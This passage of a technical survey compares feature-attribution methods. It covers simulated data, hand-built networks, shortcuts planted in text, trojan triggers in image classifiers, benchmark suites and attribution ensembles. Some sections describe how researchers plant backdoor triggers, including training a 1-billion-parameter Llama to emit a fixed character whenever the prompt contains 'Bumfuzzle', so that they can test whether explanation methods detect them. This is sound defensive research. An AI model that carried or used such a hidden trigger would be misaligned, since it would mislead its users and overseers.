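Researchers who simulate data know the rule that generated it, but an attribution describes the model, which may have learned a different rule. The data may have too few examples or too much noise for the model to learn the rule accurately. Even with unlimited data, the model may find another rule that predicts equally well. For example, if guarantors a and b are spouses who always promise the same share, the model may use b's promise instead of a's. An attribution that credits b is then right about the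 model, but a test based on a formula that uses only a would mark it wrong.

A hand-built model has no such gap, because the researchers wrote its rule, but it may not resemble the networks that people train. When researchers plant a cue, they know the rule behind part of the data, and they can check whether the model follows that rule by testing it on inputs where only the cue predicts the label.

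### Two comparisons in ecology

Ecologists compared methods for small neural networks long before most of the image studies. *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables* (Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek, 2003) tested seven methods on a network that predicts the density of brown trout nests from habitat features. One method calculated partial derivatives. Another ("perturb") added noise to one input at a time, and a third ("profile") varied one input across its range while holding the others fixed. A fourth, Garson's algorithm, used only the network's weights. The other three were stepwise methods, which add or remove inputs and record the change in the network's error.

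Gevrey and colleagues preferred partial derivatives, which gave the most complete results, followed by the profile method. The perturb method and Garson's algorithm ranked the inputs well but were unstable, and the classical stepwise method did worst. We can't tell from these results which ranking was correct, because nobody knew how much each habitat feature actually mattered.

Olden, Joy and Death (2004) made this objection in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* and repeated the comparison on simulated data. They used the same seven methods and added an eighth, connection weights, according to de Oña and Garrido (2014) in *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models*. The average similarity between the connection weights rankings and the true ones was 0.92, compared with 0.28 to 0.74 for the other methods, and only connection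 weights consistently ranked every input correctly. Garson's algorithm, the most widely used method in ecology, came last.

The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Gevrey and colleagues didn't test the 2004 winner in their 2003 study. They also judged methods by how complete and stable the results were, whereas Olden and colleagues scored them on getting the order right.

For a network with one hidden layer, the connection-weight score of feature i is

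Rᵢ = Σₖ wᵢₖ vₖ

where wᵢₖ is the weight from the feature to hidden unit k and vₖ is the weight from that unit to the output. Garson's algorithm uses the absolute values of these weights. *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks* explains why this can mislead. If a feature raises the output through one hidden unit and lowers it through another, the two effects should offset each other, but Garson's algorithm counts both toward the feature's importance.

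Connection weights can make the opposite mistake, because the formula ignores the biases and the nonlinearity of the hidden units. In the two-ReLU version of the lender's cap, the weights into both units are 1 and the weights out are 1 and −1, so each guarantor scores 1 − 1 = 0. The score is 0 for every applicant, even one with no guarantors, who would gain a full point from finding one. A simulation with roughly linear effects wouldn't expose this weakness, so Olden and colleagues' claim that their results generalise to other data needs some caution.

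De Oña and Garrido trained 50 networks on the same survey, in which bus passengers in Granada rated 12 aspects of the service. The networks had the same design and differed only in their random starting weights, yet the importance rankings varied greatly under all four methods tried. With partial derivatives, the winner in 2003, any aspect could receive any relative importance from 0% to 100%. We can't tell from survey data whether the networks relied on different aspects or the methods were unreliable.

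### Models built by hand

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) modelled *XAI-Units* on software unit tests, which each check one small piece of behaviour. They set the weights of small networks by hand so that each network does one thing, such as letting one feature cancel another. For example, a normal temperature usually suggests a lower medical risk, but not if the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. For most networks, they calculate a right answer by replacing features with a baseline, usually zero. The table gives each method's mean squared error, averaged over five trials with 1,000 test inputs each.

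| Behaviour of the model | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT | Shapley sampling | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.470 | 0.179 |
| One feature sets another's weight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.073 | 0.128 | 0.099 |
| A feature matters when it is zero | 11.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
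| Logical AND | 0.094 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.355 | 0.064 |
| Logical OR | 3.287 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.352 | 0.064 |

Every method passes the linear test, but none passes all six tests. In the cancellation test, the cancelling feature pushes a hidden unit into the region where its gradient is zero, so the three gradient-based methods assign both features an attribution of zero.

KernelSHAP's errors probably came from using too few samples. Lee and colleagues attribute them to its use of a linear model, which can't fit a nonlinear function. That explanation is doubtful because, with enough samples, KernelSHAP's weighted regression gives exact Shapley values for any model, and Shapley sampling estimates the same values with far smaller errors.

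The test with the meaningful zero has a flaw. It is meant to check that a method gives credit to a feature whose value of zero matters, as a heart rate of zero would. But Lee and colleagues define the right answer as the change in output when the feature is set to zero. If the feature is already zero, the output doesn't change, so a method passes by giving it no credit.

Another test was more successful. Some features in this model raise the logits of all the classes equally, so they don't affect the predicted probabilities and should score zero. All the methods gave them zero except DeepLIFT, which had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the error to Captum, a popular software library, which applied one of DeepLIFT's normalisation steps in the wrong place. When they corrected this, the error disappeared. If they hadn't known how the model worked, they could easily have blamed the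 method instead of the software.

They also trained ordinary networks on the same data. On the cancellation data, the error of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.175 to 0.060, perhaps because a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units and some of the gradient remains. On the data where one feature set another's weight, the error of Integrated Gradients rose from 0 to 0.084. Some of that error may come from the network, which only approximates the intended rule, but the test doesn't measure how much.

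### Cues planted in text

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) describes a film review in which one method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score of any token and two others gave it the lowest. A developer who suspected that the classifier was relying on actors' names could not have confirmed or ruled this out from these scores.

To find out which methods can expose such a shortcut, they planted their own in three datasets, two of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They added artificial examples, each a real text with special tokens inserted and a label that depended only on those tokens. In the simplest version, one token determined the label. In another, that token mattered only if a second token was also present, and in a third, the label depended on the order of two tokens.

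They then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. On test texts where only the special tokens predicted the label, every model was at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were right half the time. The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top, given as a range from its worst to its best result across the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. BERT is a transformer, and the LSTM is an older design that reads a text word by word.

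| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Euclidean norm | 0.87 to 1.00 | 0.37 to 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.34 to 0.46 | 0.20 to 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 to 0.59 | 0.35 to 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.47 to 0.99 | 0.71 to 1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.59 to 1.00 | 0.66 to 1.00 |

The plain gradient was the best method for BERT, although other researchers had dismissed it because its norm has no sign. On the LSTM, it usually found only one of the two planted tokens. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy.

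How the analyst reduces a token's derivatives to one number mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging them lets positive and negative values cancel, which more than halved the gradient's score on BERT. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why an earlier study that used averages found single-token shortcuts only 12% to 13% of the time.

These results come from a single training run per model. Also, when a token counted only in the presence of a second one, the accuracy check could not detect a model that ignored the second token, because every artificial test text contained both. Such a model would still have been about 100% accurate. The lone tokens that the researchers scattered through the ordinary training texts discouraged this, but if a model did ignore the second token, a method that found only the first would have been right.

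Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which they trained to answer with one fixed Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". They then compared the attribution on that word with the positive attribution on other words. In a version trained especially hard to respond to the trigger, removing one token at a time scored a perfect 1.00, Shapley sampling 0.67, LIME 0.37, KernelSHAP 0.14 and Integrated Gradients 0.04. In a version that kept more of its general ability, the methods ranked in the same order, but none scored above 0.08.

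### Triggers planted in images

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, planted triggers, also called trojans, in an image classifier. They pasted a small picture onto one in every 3,000 training images and changed those images' labels, so that adding a smiley face, for example, made the network classify an image as a bullfrog. Each of the four pasted triggers worked on at least 85% of suitable images.

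One study applied 16 attribution methods to 100 images with triggers and measured the average pixel-by-pixel distance between each map and a correct map with 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Most methods usually beat an edge detector but almost always did worse than a blank map of all zeros. Occlusion was the only method that frequently beat the blank map.

Casper and colleagues add that a map can score worse than a blank one and still be informative, since it doesn't have to cover the whole trigger to draw a person's attention to it. The arithmetic supports them. The trigger covers 64 × 64 of the image's 224 × 224 pixels, or about 8%, so a blank map has an average error of about 0.08. A map with 1 on every pixel of the trigger and 0.1 everywhere else would have a higher error, about 0.09, though the trigger would be obvious in it. They also point out that a map highlighting only a single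 pixel of the trigger would score better than the blank map.

A later version of the paper, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, adds a second network and replaces the distance with a correlation, which would give that map a perfect score. Occlusion was now the only method that consistently beat the edge detector, although Casper and colleagues warn that it has trouble with very small features, very large ones and sets of features. Five others, including the gradient and LIME, did slightly better than the edge detector on average. The blank map therefore doesn't fully explain the poor results.

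The correct map is debatable for two of the four triggers. For instance, a green star made the network answer "orangutan" only if it was pasted onto a picture of a wallet. The answer depended on both the star and the wallet, so a method that highlighted both would have been right, but the test counted the wallet as an error.

A related problem affects the image tests of Lee and colleagues, who trained networks to name shapes on textured backgrounds unrelated to the label. Three methods placed about 95% of the attribution on the shape for a convolutional network, which builds up its answer from small neighbourhoods of pixels, but only about 70% for a vision transformer. However, the transformer was right only 82% of the time, so it may have been using the background, in which case the maps would be faithful.

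### Faults that nobody planted

All these tests supply inputs that contain the cue. Casper and colleagues note that an engineer looking for an unknown fault may not have any such inputs, and no attribution method can highlight a trigger that isn't in the image. For this reason they also tested nine methods meant to construct the trigger from scratch. An engineer who does have such inputs may not need attributions, because she could collect the model's mistakes and look for what they have in common. To show that attribution is useful for debugging, researchers would have to compare it with that simpler search.

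Still, heatmaps have helped people find real faults in models. Bastings and colleagues mention medical classifiers that relied on doctors' marks in the images, and a classifier that recognised horses by a watermark. The marks and the watermark were in the ordinary data, but nobody had thought to look for them. Ziegler and colleagues (2022) also used attributions to decide which words to change to fool a text classifier, though this took a lot of human effort and explored only small variations on existing texts.

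Researchers can test directly whether attributions help people. They show participants a model's predictions, some with attributions and some without, and ask them to predict the model's output for a new input or to say whether the model has a fault. In the first task, the right answer is the model's actual output, so researchers don't have to decide what a correct attribution looks like.

The results have been mostly discouraging. Casper and colleagues cite Hase and Bansal (2020), Adebayo and colleagues (2020) and Denain and Steinhardt (2022) as evidence that attributions often fail to help people make predictions that generalize to new inputs, although some methods occasionally succeeded. Adebayo and colleagues later published *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* (2022).

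Such a study can produce a poor result even when the attributions are faithful, because the participants may misread them. For example, a loan officer might take guarantor a's Shapley value of 0.5 to mean that the score would fall by half a point if a withdrew.

### When the known answer favours a method

We know the lender's function completely, but the gradient (0, 0, 0.6), occlusion (0, 0, 0.3) and the Shapley values (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) are each correct by their own definition of importance. The table shows each method's mean squared error under all three definitions, with a baseline of zero.

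| Method | Right answer: gradient | Right answer: removal | Right answer: Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Occlusion | 0.03 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Shapley values | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0 |

Each method scores perfectly on a benchmark that uses the method's own definition to set the correct answers. Such a benchmark measures how closely other methods approximate the chosen one, which is useful only to someone who already accepts that method's definition.

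The right answer in a test can depend on the order in which features are removed, and this can be hard to spot. Suppose the lender adds 0.3 for income unless a fraud flag is raised, and an applicant has both an income of 1 and a flag, so these two features add nothing to her score. In their cancellation test, Lee and colleagues remove the cancelling feature first and then the other one, which makes the correct attributions −0.3 for the flag and 0.3 for income. The same applicant also fits their test where one feature sets another's weight, because the flag sets income's weight to zero. That test removes the features in the opposite order, so the correct attribution for both is 0.

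A method that gives both features 0, as the gradient-based methods did in the cancellation test, is therefore wrong under one rule and exactly right under the other. Shapley values average over the two orders and give −0.15 and 0.15, so they are wrong under both rules. This explains much of the pattern in Lee and colleagues' results, where Shapley sampling did best on the cancellation test and the gradient-based methods did best on the other test.

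Studies of text classifiers have had similar trouble. Bastings and colleagues list researchers who judged correctness by human reasoning, gradients, changes in the predicted probability or a simpler substitute model, and who recommended different methods.

Planted cues reduce the problem, because the test measures only which features matter and not how much. Some of the problem remains, because a trigger is a feature whose presence changes the output, which is close to what occlusion measures. When only the trigger word affects a language model's answer, removing any other word changes nothing, so removing one token at a time is almost guaranteed to get a perfect score. Occlusion's success with the image triggers may have a similar cause, although the gradient's success on BERT shows that such tests don't always favour removal methods.

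Methods can be compared most fairly on cases where their definitions agree on the answer. For example, the gradient, occlusion, Integrated Gradients, and Shapley values with fixed or independent replacement should all give zero to a feature that the model ignores. Only conditional replacement can give such a feature credit, as it did with the applicant's tax bill. A test of this kind exposed the error in Captum. But such a test can detect only undeserved credit, so the gradient would pass it even though it gives both guarantors zero.

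## How systematic the comparisons have been

In 2017, Ancona and colleagues wrote that nobody had made an exhaustive empirical comparison of attribution methods. Researchers have since built benchmark suites, run large comparisons and proposed hundreds of ways to score an attribution. But the large comparisons don't control for several choices known to change the result, such as the baseline and the network, so they can't show why one method beat another.

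There are many metrics for evaluating explanations. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) reviewed automatic evaluation, meaning tests that need no human participants, for every kind of explanation, not only feature attribution. They found 362 relevant publications and sorted the metrics into 41 groups of similar ones. They also counted the metrics in earlier work, including three projects that evaluate attributions: OpenXAI, by Agarwal and colleagues; Quantus, a software toolkit by Hedström and colleagues; and LATEC, by Klein and colleagues, which is limited to computer vision.

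| Project | Metrics | Properties measured |
|---|---|---|
| OpenXAI | 11 | faithfulness, stability |
| Quantus | 27 | faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, axioms, randomisation |
| LATEC | 20 | faithfulness, robustness, complexity |

Such suites make it easy to run many tests on a new method, but they don't settle which tests to believe.

### How far the large comparisons go

*Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) reports a broad comparison on eight image datasets. It gives the number of methods as 14 but lists 17. The table shows this comparison alongside two from earlier sections.

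| Comparison | Methods | Models | Datasets | Metrics | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stassin and colleagues | 9, plus 3 dummies | 3 | 2 | 14 | faithfulness metrics disagreed |
| Gevaert and colleagues | 17 | 8, of 3 designs | 8 | 14 | no method won across datasets and metrics |
| Huang and Chan | 8 | 2 | 5 | 2 | no method was clearly best on sufficiency |

For each dataset, Gevaert and colleagues scored the methods on 256 correctly classified images. Besides deletion, insertion and infidelity, they used a test called Impact Coverage. It adds an adversarial patch, a small picture designed to change the prediction, and checks whether the attribution finds it:

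Impact Coverage = |T ∩ P| / |T ∪ P|

P is the set of pixels under the patch, and T is the equally large set of pixels with the highest attributions. A score of 1 means the two sets are identical.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, most methods beat random attributions on nearly every metric. On Fashion-MNIST, which has clothing images of the same small size, SmoothGrad, VarGrad, guided backpropagation and the Grad-CAM family did significantly worse than the rest. On the largest images, methods that produce coarse maps, such as Grad-CAM and LIME, tended to do better on Impact Coverage, but the deletion metric gave different results. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that only a few pixels of the patch may matter, in which case a fine-grained map that found just those pixels would get a low coverage score.

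The clearest reversal was between DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, a slower method that averages DeepLIFT over several baselines. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP scored better on 60% to 80% of the images for most metrics. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST, DeepLIFT scored better on most images for almost every metric. Gevaert and colleagues conclude that relative performance depends strongly on the dataset. However, each dataset was tested with a different network: a small convolutional network for MNIST, ResNet20 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet18 for ImageNet. The reversal could therefore come from the network, the images or both.

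Gevaert and colleagues also conclude that different replacement values give largely redundant information, which seems to contradict the finding by Picard and colleagues that the replacement value changes the ranking of methods. On ImageNet, deletion scores with average-coloured pixels correlated at 0.87 with scores from blurring and 0.85 with scores from random pixels. But Gevaert and colleagues appear to calculate each correlation across images for one method at a time and then average over the methods. A high correlation then shows that the same images score well under both replacements, perhaps because the network is very confident about them. The two replacements could still rank the methods in opposite orders.

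Gevaert and colleagues recommend that practitioners run their own benchmark in six steps. Practitioners first choose a reference attribution, such as random numbers or an edge detector, and select metrics, possibly after a pilot study. They then exclude methods that fail the weight-randomisation check, run the remaining methods, test each against the reference, and compare the best ones in pairs.

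They demonstrated this on ImageNet, starting with 64 images. They kept only metrics that ranked the methods fairly consistently from image to image, using Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

A value of 1 means the same ranking on every image, and they discarded metrics below 0.3. This helps remove noisy metrics, but a metric can be consistent and still wrong, as Max-Sensitivity is for a fixed heatmap. DeepSHAP scored better on some metrics and Grad-CAM on others, so the demonstration produced no single winner.

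The randomisation step also needs care. XRAI, a method that scores whole regions, passed on MNIST, where its developers had tested it, but failed on other datasets. The maximum correlation allowed for a pass also differed, at 0.2 in the study's main experiments and 0.05 in its demonstration.

### What researchers publish and what practitioners use

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the field has developed methods before deciding what they are for. To document this, they surveyed 617 explainability papers from the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They searched abstracts for four keywords, used a language model to select the papers mainly about explainability, and had it answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed.

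| Claim | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Proposes a new method as its main contribution | 77% |
| Demonstrates or discusses a practical application | 76% |
| Evaluates faithfulness | 56% |
| Proposes a new evaluation metric | 17% |
| Gives a formal definition of an explainability objective | 11% |
| Includes a user study | 11% |

Papers in the survey were classified as either introducing a new method or analyzing existing ones. Papers that mainly compare methods should therefore be among the 23% classified as analysis, along with every other kind of analysis. Only 18% of all the papers were about feature attribution, so the survey describes explainability research in general.

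The smaller percentages are uncertain. The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%), but with so few checked, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. An error rate of 12% would be as large as the share of papers with formal definitions. Such errors are much less likely to explain the 77%, especially as it varied only between 75% and 80% across the conferences.

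Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Feature attribution was the most popular kind, but its 24 users named 16 techniques. About 53% of all respondents chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 47% because it was popular, and 29% because rigorous research supported it. Not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a problem for 44%, although about three quarters found the methods at least moderately helpful. The sample is small, and people who like these methods may have been more willing to answer.

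Only 35% had used quantitative metrics. Moshkovitz and colleagues think practitioners ignore the metrics because nobody has shown that they are relevant to real work. That may be right, but the reported answers don't establish the reason, and the metrics could instead be hard to use.

They recommend that every paper define its objective precisely, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness, describe a real use, and evaluate the method with people in that setting. They want researchers to treat a property such as stability as a hypothesis and check whether it predicts how well people do a particular task. They don't ask for a halt to new methods or for one universal benchmark.

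One objection is that deep learning also advanced through trial and error before there was much theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that progress in deep learning was clear because predictions measurably improved. Their argument seems stronger, because if metrics disagree about which attribution is better, a new method that scores higher on one of them may not be an improvement.

### What is still missing

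Few comparisons use the same baseline for every method and then vary that baseline, although a deletion test tends to favour methods whose baseline equals the value the test substitutes for deleted features.

Most comparisons also account for only part of the sampling error. Gevaert and colleagues tested for significance across images but used one trained network per dataset, so a significant difference over 256 images may not hold if the network is retrained.

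Few tests are designed around a user's question. A deletion score, for example, combines the effects of removing one feature, ten features and nearly all of them, although an analyst may care about only one of these cases.

Comparisons rarely include both classical global sensitivity methods and machine-learning ones. Palar and colleagues compared Sobol indices with averaged Shapley values, but on engineering problems. None of the 17 methods in the image benchmark uses Morris screening or Sobol indices. The benchmark also omits occlusion, although it is an obvious baseline for slower methods.

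Comparisons on large language models are limited. Those described earlier use models of up to around 8 billion parameters, and some work on "large language models" uses much smaller ones. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compared three methods on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, using one dataset of short sentences labelled by sentiment. Integrated Gradients performed best, but the evaluation was qualitative and partly favoured explanations that matched intuition. The study gives little reason to expect the same result on a current model.

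Another obstacle, besides scale, is that a language model produces a sequence. Sarpong and Commey point out that the analyst therefore has to decide whether to explain one token, the whole answer or its correctness. The features could be tokens, sentences, retrieved documents or worked examples in the prompt. Two studies that choose differently may not be comparable even if they use the same model.

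### A comparison that would fill the gap

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. It lists most of the choices that a benchmark would have to control, though it was not designed for that purpose. The right-hand column shows how a comparison could handle each item.

| What to report | In the comparison |
|---|---|
| 1. Model, training and the output explained | fix the output, vary the model |
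| 2. Definition and grouping of features, and any processing of the map | fix |
| 3. Baseline | vary over the same set for every method that uses one |
| 4. Rule for missing features, or distribution of perturbed inputs | match where possible, then vary |
| 5. Path or sampling design | keep each method's standard version |
| 6. Axioms satisfied | report |
| 7. Number of samples, random seeds and approximation error | increase samples until results settle |
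| 8. Randomisation checks | run on every model |
| 9. At least one faithfulness and one stability metric | add tests of specific user questions |
| 10. Known failure modes | report |

They also give a four-step protocol for deciding whether two methods really disagree. The analyst checks that both explain the same output and use the same features, then compares their baselines and rules for missing features. Next, she measures each method's approximation error against a run with more samples. She should report a substantive disagreement only if everything matches. The gradient and Integrated Gradients can never match on every choice, but a benchmark can still compare them by testing how well each answers a stated question.

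In the running example, each method would pick the feature or features it ranks highest and be scored by how far the lender's output falls when those features change. Integrated Gradients uses a baseline of zero, and removing a feature means replacing it with zero.

| Change | Largest possible fall | Gradient | Occlusion | Integrated Gradients | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce one feature by 0.1 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0 | 0.019 |
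| Remove one feature | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Remove two features | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.53 |

The random ranking beats the gradient and occlusion in the last row because it sometimes picks both guarantors. Without this control, a fall of 0.3 might look like a partial success.

Real models have too many features for an exhaustive search, but grouping them into larger features makes one possible. An image divided into 16 patches has 16 single patches, 120 pairs and 560 groups of three. Finding the best single patch, the best pair and the best group of three takes 696 runs, plus one for the original image, far fewer than the 4,000 or more masks that RISE used. The same method works for a prompt divided into 16 passages, with the logit of one chosen next token as the output.

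The comparison should also include a global question, such as which columns of a table an analyst can hold constant. It would compare Morris screening and Sobol indices with averages of absolute local attributions. Each method's score would be the mean squared change in the output when the columns it ranks lowest stay fixed and the others vary. Because dependent features can distort these measures, the test should use both independently sampled columns and real records.

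Each test should apply every method to the same trained model, inputs and logit, with the same feature groups and a stated limit on computation. The comparison should vary the network and dataset separately. Three network designs, three datasets and five training runs of each combination would give 45 networks. For methods that need a baseline, testing three baselines with each of three replacement values would show whether a method does best only when its baseline matches the replacement value. Retraining a large language model is impractical, so researchers would have to use several existing models and report the results for each separately.

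Every image test should include random rankings, an edge detector and occlusion. The edge detector shows how well a method can do by outlining objects without using the network, while occlusion shows what a simple direct measurement achieves. For text, a ranking by word rarity could serve the same purpose as the edge detector. Some participants should also try to predict the model's response to a changed input, given attributions, occlusion results or no explanation, to test whether the automatic scores predict any benefit to people.

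Uncertainty estimates should include variation from repeated runs of each random method, the choice of images and the training of the network. The analysis should resample whole training runs as well as images, because images explained on one network are not independent evidence about other networks. For each pair of methods, researchers could report the average difference in score and the share of images on which one beats the other. A share of 60% over 256 images has a 95% interval of about 54% to 66% before allowing for variation between training runs. Researchers should also choose each method's settings on separate images and correct for the number of tests. Comparing all 136 pairs of 17 methods on 14 metrics takes 1,904 tests. At a 1% threshold, about 19 would look significant even if no real differences existed.

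### What a comparison could still establish

Many researchers would reply that we shouldn't expect a general ranking, because the methods answer different questions. Sarpong and Commey trace many apparent failures to using a method for a question it was not designed to answer. The lender's table supports this view, since the best method is different when the question is about removing two features rather than one.

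This is a good argument against a single leaderboard, but comparisons are still useful because several methods are often meant to answer the same question, or to approximate the same quantity with different amounts of computation. A comparison could show how many samples KernelSHAP needs before its error stops affecting the ranking, or whether DeepSHAP's extra computation improves the answer to a particular question. It could also identify methods that need more computation than occlusion but do no better on any of the questions tested. An analyst could then rule those methods out for similar uses without first deciding what importance means in general.

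## Combining several methods into one attribution

The best method depends on the question, but people often want a single answer. An attribution ensemble merges the results of several methods into one list. The idea comes from prediction, where averaging several models usually helps because their errors partly cancel. Averaging attributions helps only to the extent that the differences between methods are errors, and many of those differences are not errors.

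### From several lists to one

The analyst chooses the methods to combine, called the members, and puts their scores on a common scale. She then combines the scores for each feature and reports how widely the members' scores spread around the result. In the running example, suppose the members are the gradient, with scores (0, 0, 0.6); occlusion, with (0, 0, 0.3); and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, with (0.5, 0.5, 0.3).

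Scaling is necessary because methods can produce numbers of very different sizes. In *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques*, Mahlau and Nolde (2022) averaged seven kinds of heatmap and found that one dominated the result without scaling. An analyst can divide each list by its sum, keep only the ranks, or use min–max scaling, which maps the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1. The table shows the average for two sets of members, in the order a, b, c.

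| Scaling | Gradient, occlusion, Integrated Gradients | Gradient, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17, 0.17, 0.40 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.40 |
| Divide by the sum | 0.13, 0.13, 0.74 | 0.26, 0.26, 0.49 |
| Min–max | 0.33, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.33 |
| Ranks (1 is highest) | 2.17, 2.17, 1.67 | 1.83, 1.83, 2.33 |

If we divide the scores by their sum, replacing occlusion with Shapley values cuts income's share from 0.74 to 0.49, but income still comes first. With min–max scaling or ranks, the same replacement puts the guarantors first. Min–max scaling widens the gap in Integrated Gradients from 0.5 versus 0.3 to 1 versus 0, which gives that method more influence. The methods still disagree, and which feature comes first in the combined attribution depends on the methods included and the scale used.

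Mahlau and Nolde found no scaling that was best on every test. Min–max scaling gave the best insertion score, and dividing by the total magnitude or by the Euclidean length gave the best deletion score. They preferred standardising each list, which scored close to the best on both tests.

Min–max scaling gives the most negative feature a score of 0, so strong evidence against a class looks like no evidence. Dividing by the sum makes scores very large in magnitude when the positive and negative ones nearly cancel.

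The mean is the simplest way to combine the scaled lists. A median follows the majority. With the original three members and lists that sum to 1, the median is (0, 0, 1), so the guarantors get zero attribution. Voting also follows the majority, and income wins a vote for the top feature by two to one.

Whichever rule is used to combine the methods, the analyst should report the range of their individual scores next to the combined score. A reader who sees only a mean of 0.13 for the guarantor feature can't tell that two methods gave it 0 and the third gave it 0.38.

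### What the mean guarantees

Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, give the main theoretical argument for averaging. Suppose that a prediction has one true attribution T. Let Eⱼ be the attribution from member j, and let Ē be the mean of all J members. Each member's error splits into two parts:

Eⱼ − T = (Ē − T) + (Eⱼ − Ē)

We square the length of both sides and average over the members. The cross term is 2(Ē − T) · (Eⱼ − Ē), and its average is zero because deviations from a mean always sum to zero. That leaves

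‖Ē − T‖² = (1/J) Σⱼ ‖Eⱼ − T‖² − (1/J) Σⱼ ‖Eⱼ − Ē‖²

The squared error of the mean therefore equals the members' average squared error minus their spread. The spread can't be negative, so the mean is at least as accurate as the average member, and more accurate unless all the members are identical.

In the running example, we scale each list to sum to 1 and suppose that Integrated Gradients is correct. The gradient and occlusion then each have a squared error of 0.89 and Integrated Gradients has 0, for an average of 0.59. The spread is 0.20, so the mean of the three lists has an error of 0.39, which is lower than the average error but higher than that of Integrated Gradients.

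If the gradient is correct instead, the average error is 0.30 and the mean's error is 0.10. The spread is 0.20 in both cases because it doesn't depend on T. An analyst who doesn't know the truth can therefore calculate how much averaging improves on a typical member, but not how wrong the mean still is.

Rieger and Hansen interpret the spread as epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty from a lack of knowledge. But in the example we know the lender's function and all three calculations are exact, so the spread there doesn't come from a lack of knowledge. The identity holds for any list T, so it is not evidence that one true attribution exists.

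For the mean to beat the best member, the members' errors have to differ in direction. Suppose the errors average zero, have the same expected square s², and have a correlation of ρ between every pair. The expected squared error of the mean is then

s² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/J]

Averaging five attributions with independent errors removes 80% of the squared error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging five removes only 16%, and averaging any number can't remove more than 20%. Averaging several variants of the gradient may therefore improve little on using one.

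### How much simple averages gain

Rieger and Hansen tested the mean of five methods on five image classifiers. They used a deletion test that removes whole image segments and gives a higher score when the output falls faster.

| Network | Best single method | Mean of five |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Grad-CAM, 78.7 | 79.9 |
| ResNet101 | Grad-CAM, 77.8 | 81.1 |
| ResNet50 | Guided backpropagation, 80.9 | 80.9 |
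| VGG19 | Grad-CAM, 86.1 | 86.6 |
| Xception | SmoothGrad, 75.0 | 76.7 |

They report that the mean beat every individual method on all networks except ResNet50, where it tied with the best one. This is good evidence for averaging, because they didn't tune the mean on the test and the best individual method varied between networks. On two sets of small images, where they used the Sensitivity-n test instead, the mean was only among the best methods.

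Their second rule divides each pixel's mean by the standard deviation of the members' scores plus a constant, which lowers the score of pixels on which the members disagree. They set the constant to ten times the average standard deviation. A pixel with average disagreement therefore loses only about 9% of its score compared with a pixel on which all the members agree. This small penalty explains why the rule scored at most half a point more than the plain mean.

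Mahlau and Nolde also penalised disagreement, with formulas from Bayesian optimisation, a technique for deciding which experiment to run next. Despite the title of their paper, they did not optimise the members' weights. They applied each formula to the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the members' scores at each pixel. The best was

score = μ − 0.5σ

On photographs, it raised the insertion score from 0.381 to 0.390 and left the deletion score almost unchanged. The factor 0.5 was chosen using these same photographs and metrics. On traffic signs, the same factor improved insertion from 0.674 to 0.680 and deletion from 0.067 to 0.066. The gain seems real but small, and nobody tested it on a different kind of metric. Most of the more elaborate formulas did worse than the plain mean.

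The two penalties can change a feature's share in opposite directions. In the running example, the plain mean gives income 74% of the total. Dividing by σ, without the added constant, reduces this to 59%, because income has the largest standard deviation. Subtracting half of σ raises it to 88%, because the guarantors' standard deviations are larger than their means.

Adding more methods to the mean doesn't always improve it. When Mahlau and Nolde added the seven methods from best to worst, the fourth, fifth and seventh lowered the mean's insertion score, and the deletion score was best with only two methods. They still recommend using every available method, because the losses were small and finding the best subset takes a lot of work.

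### Choosing the weights

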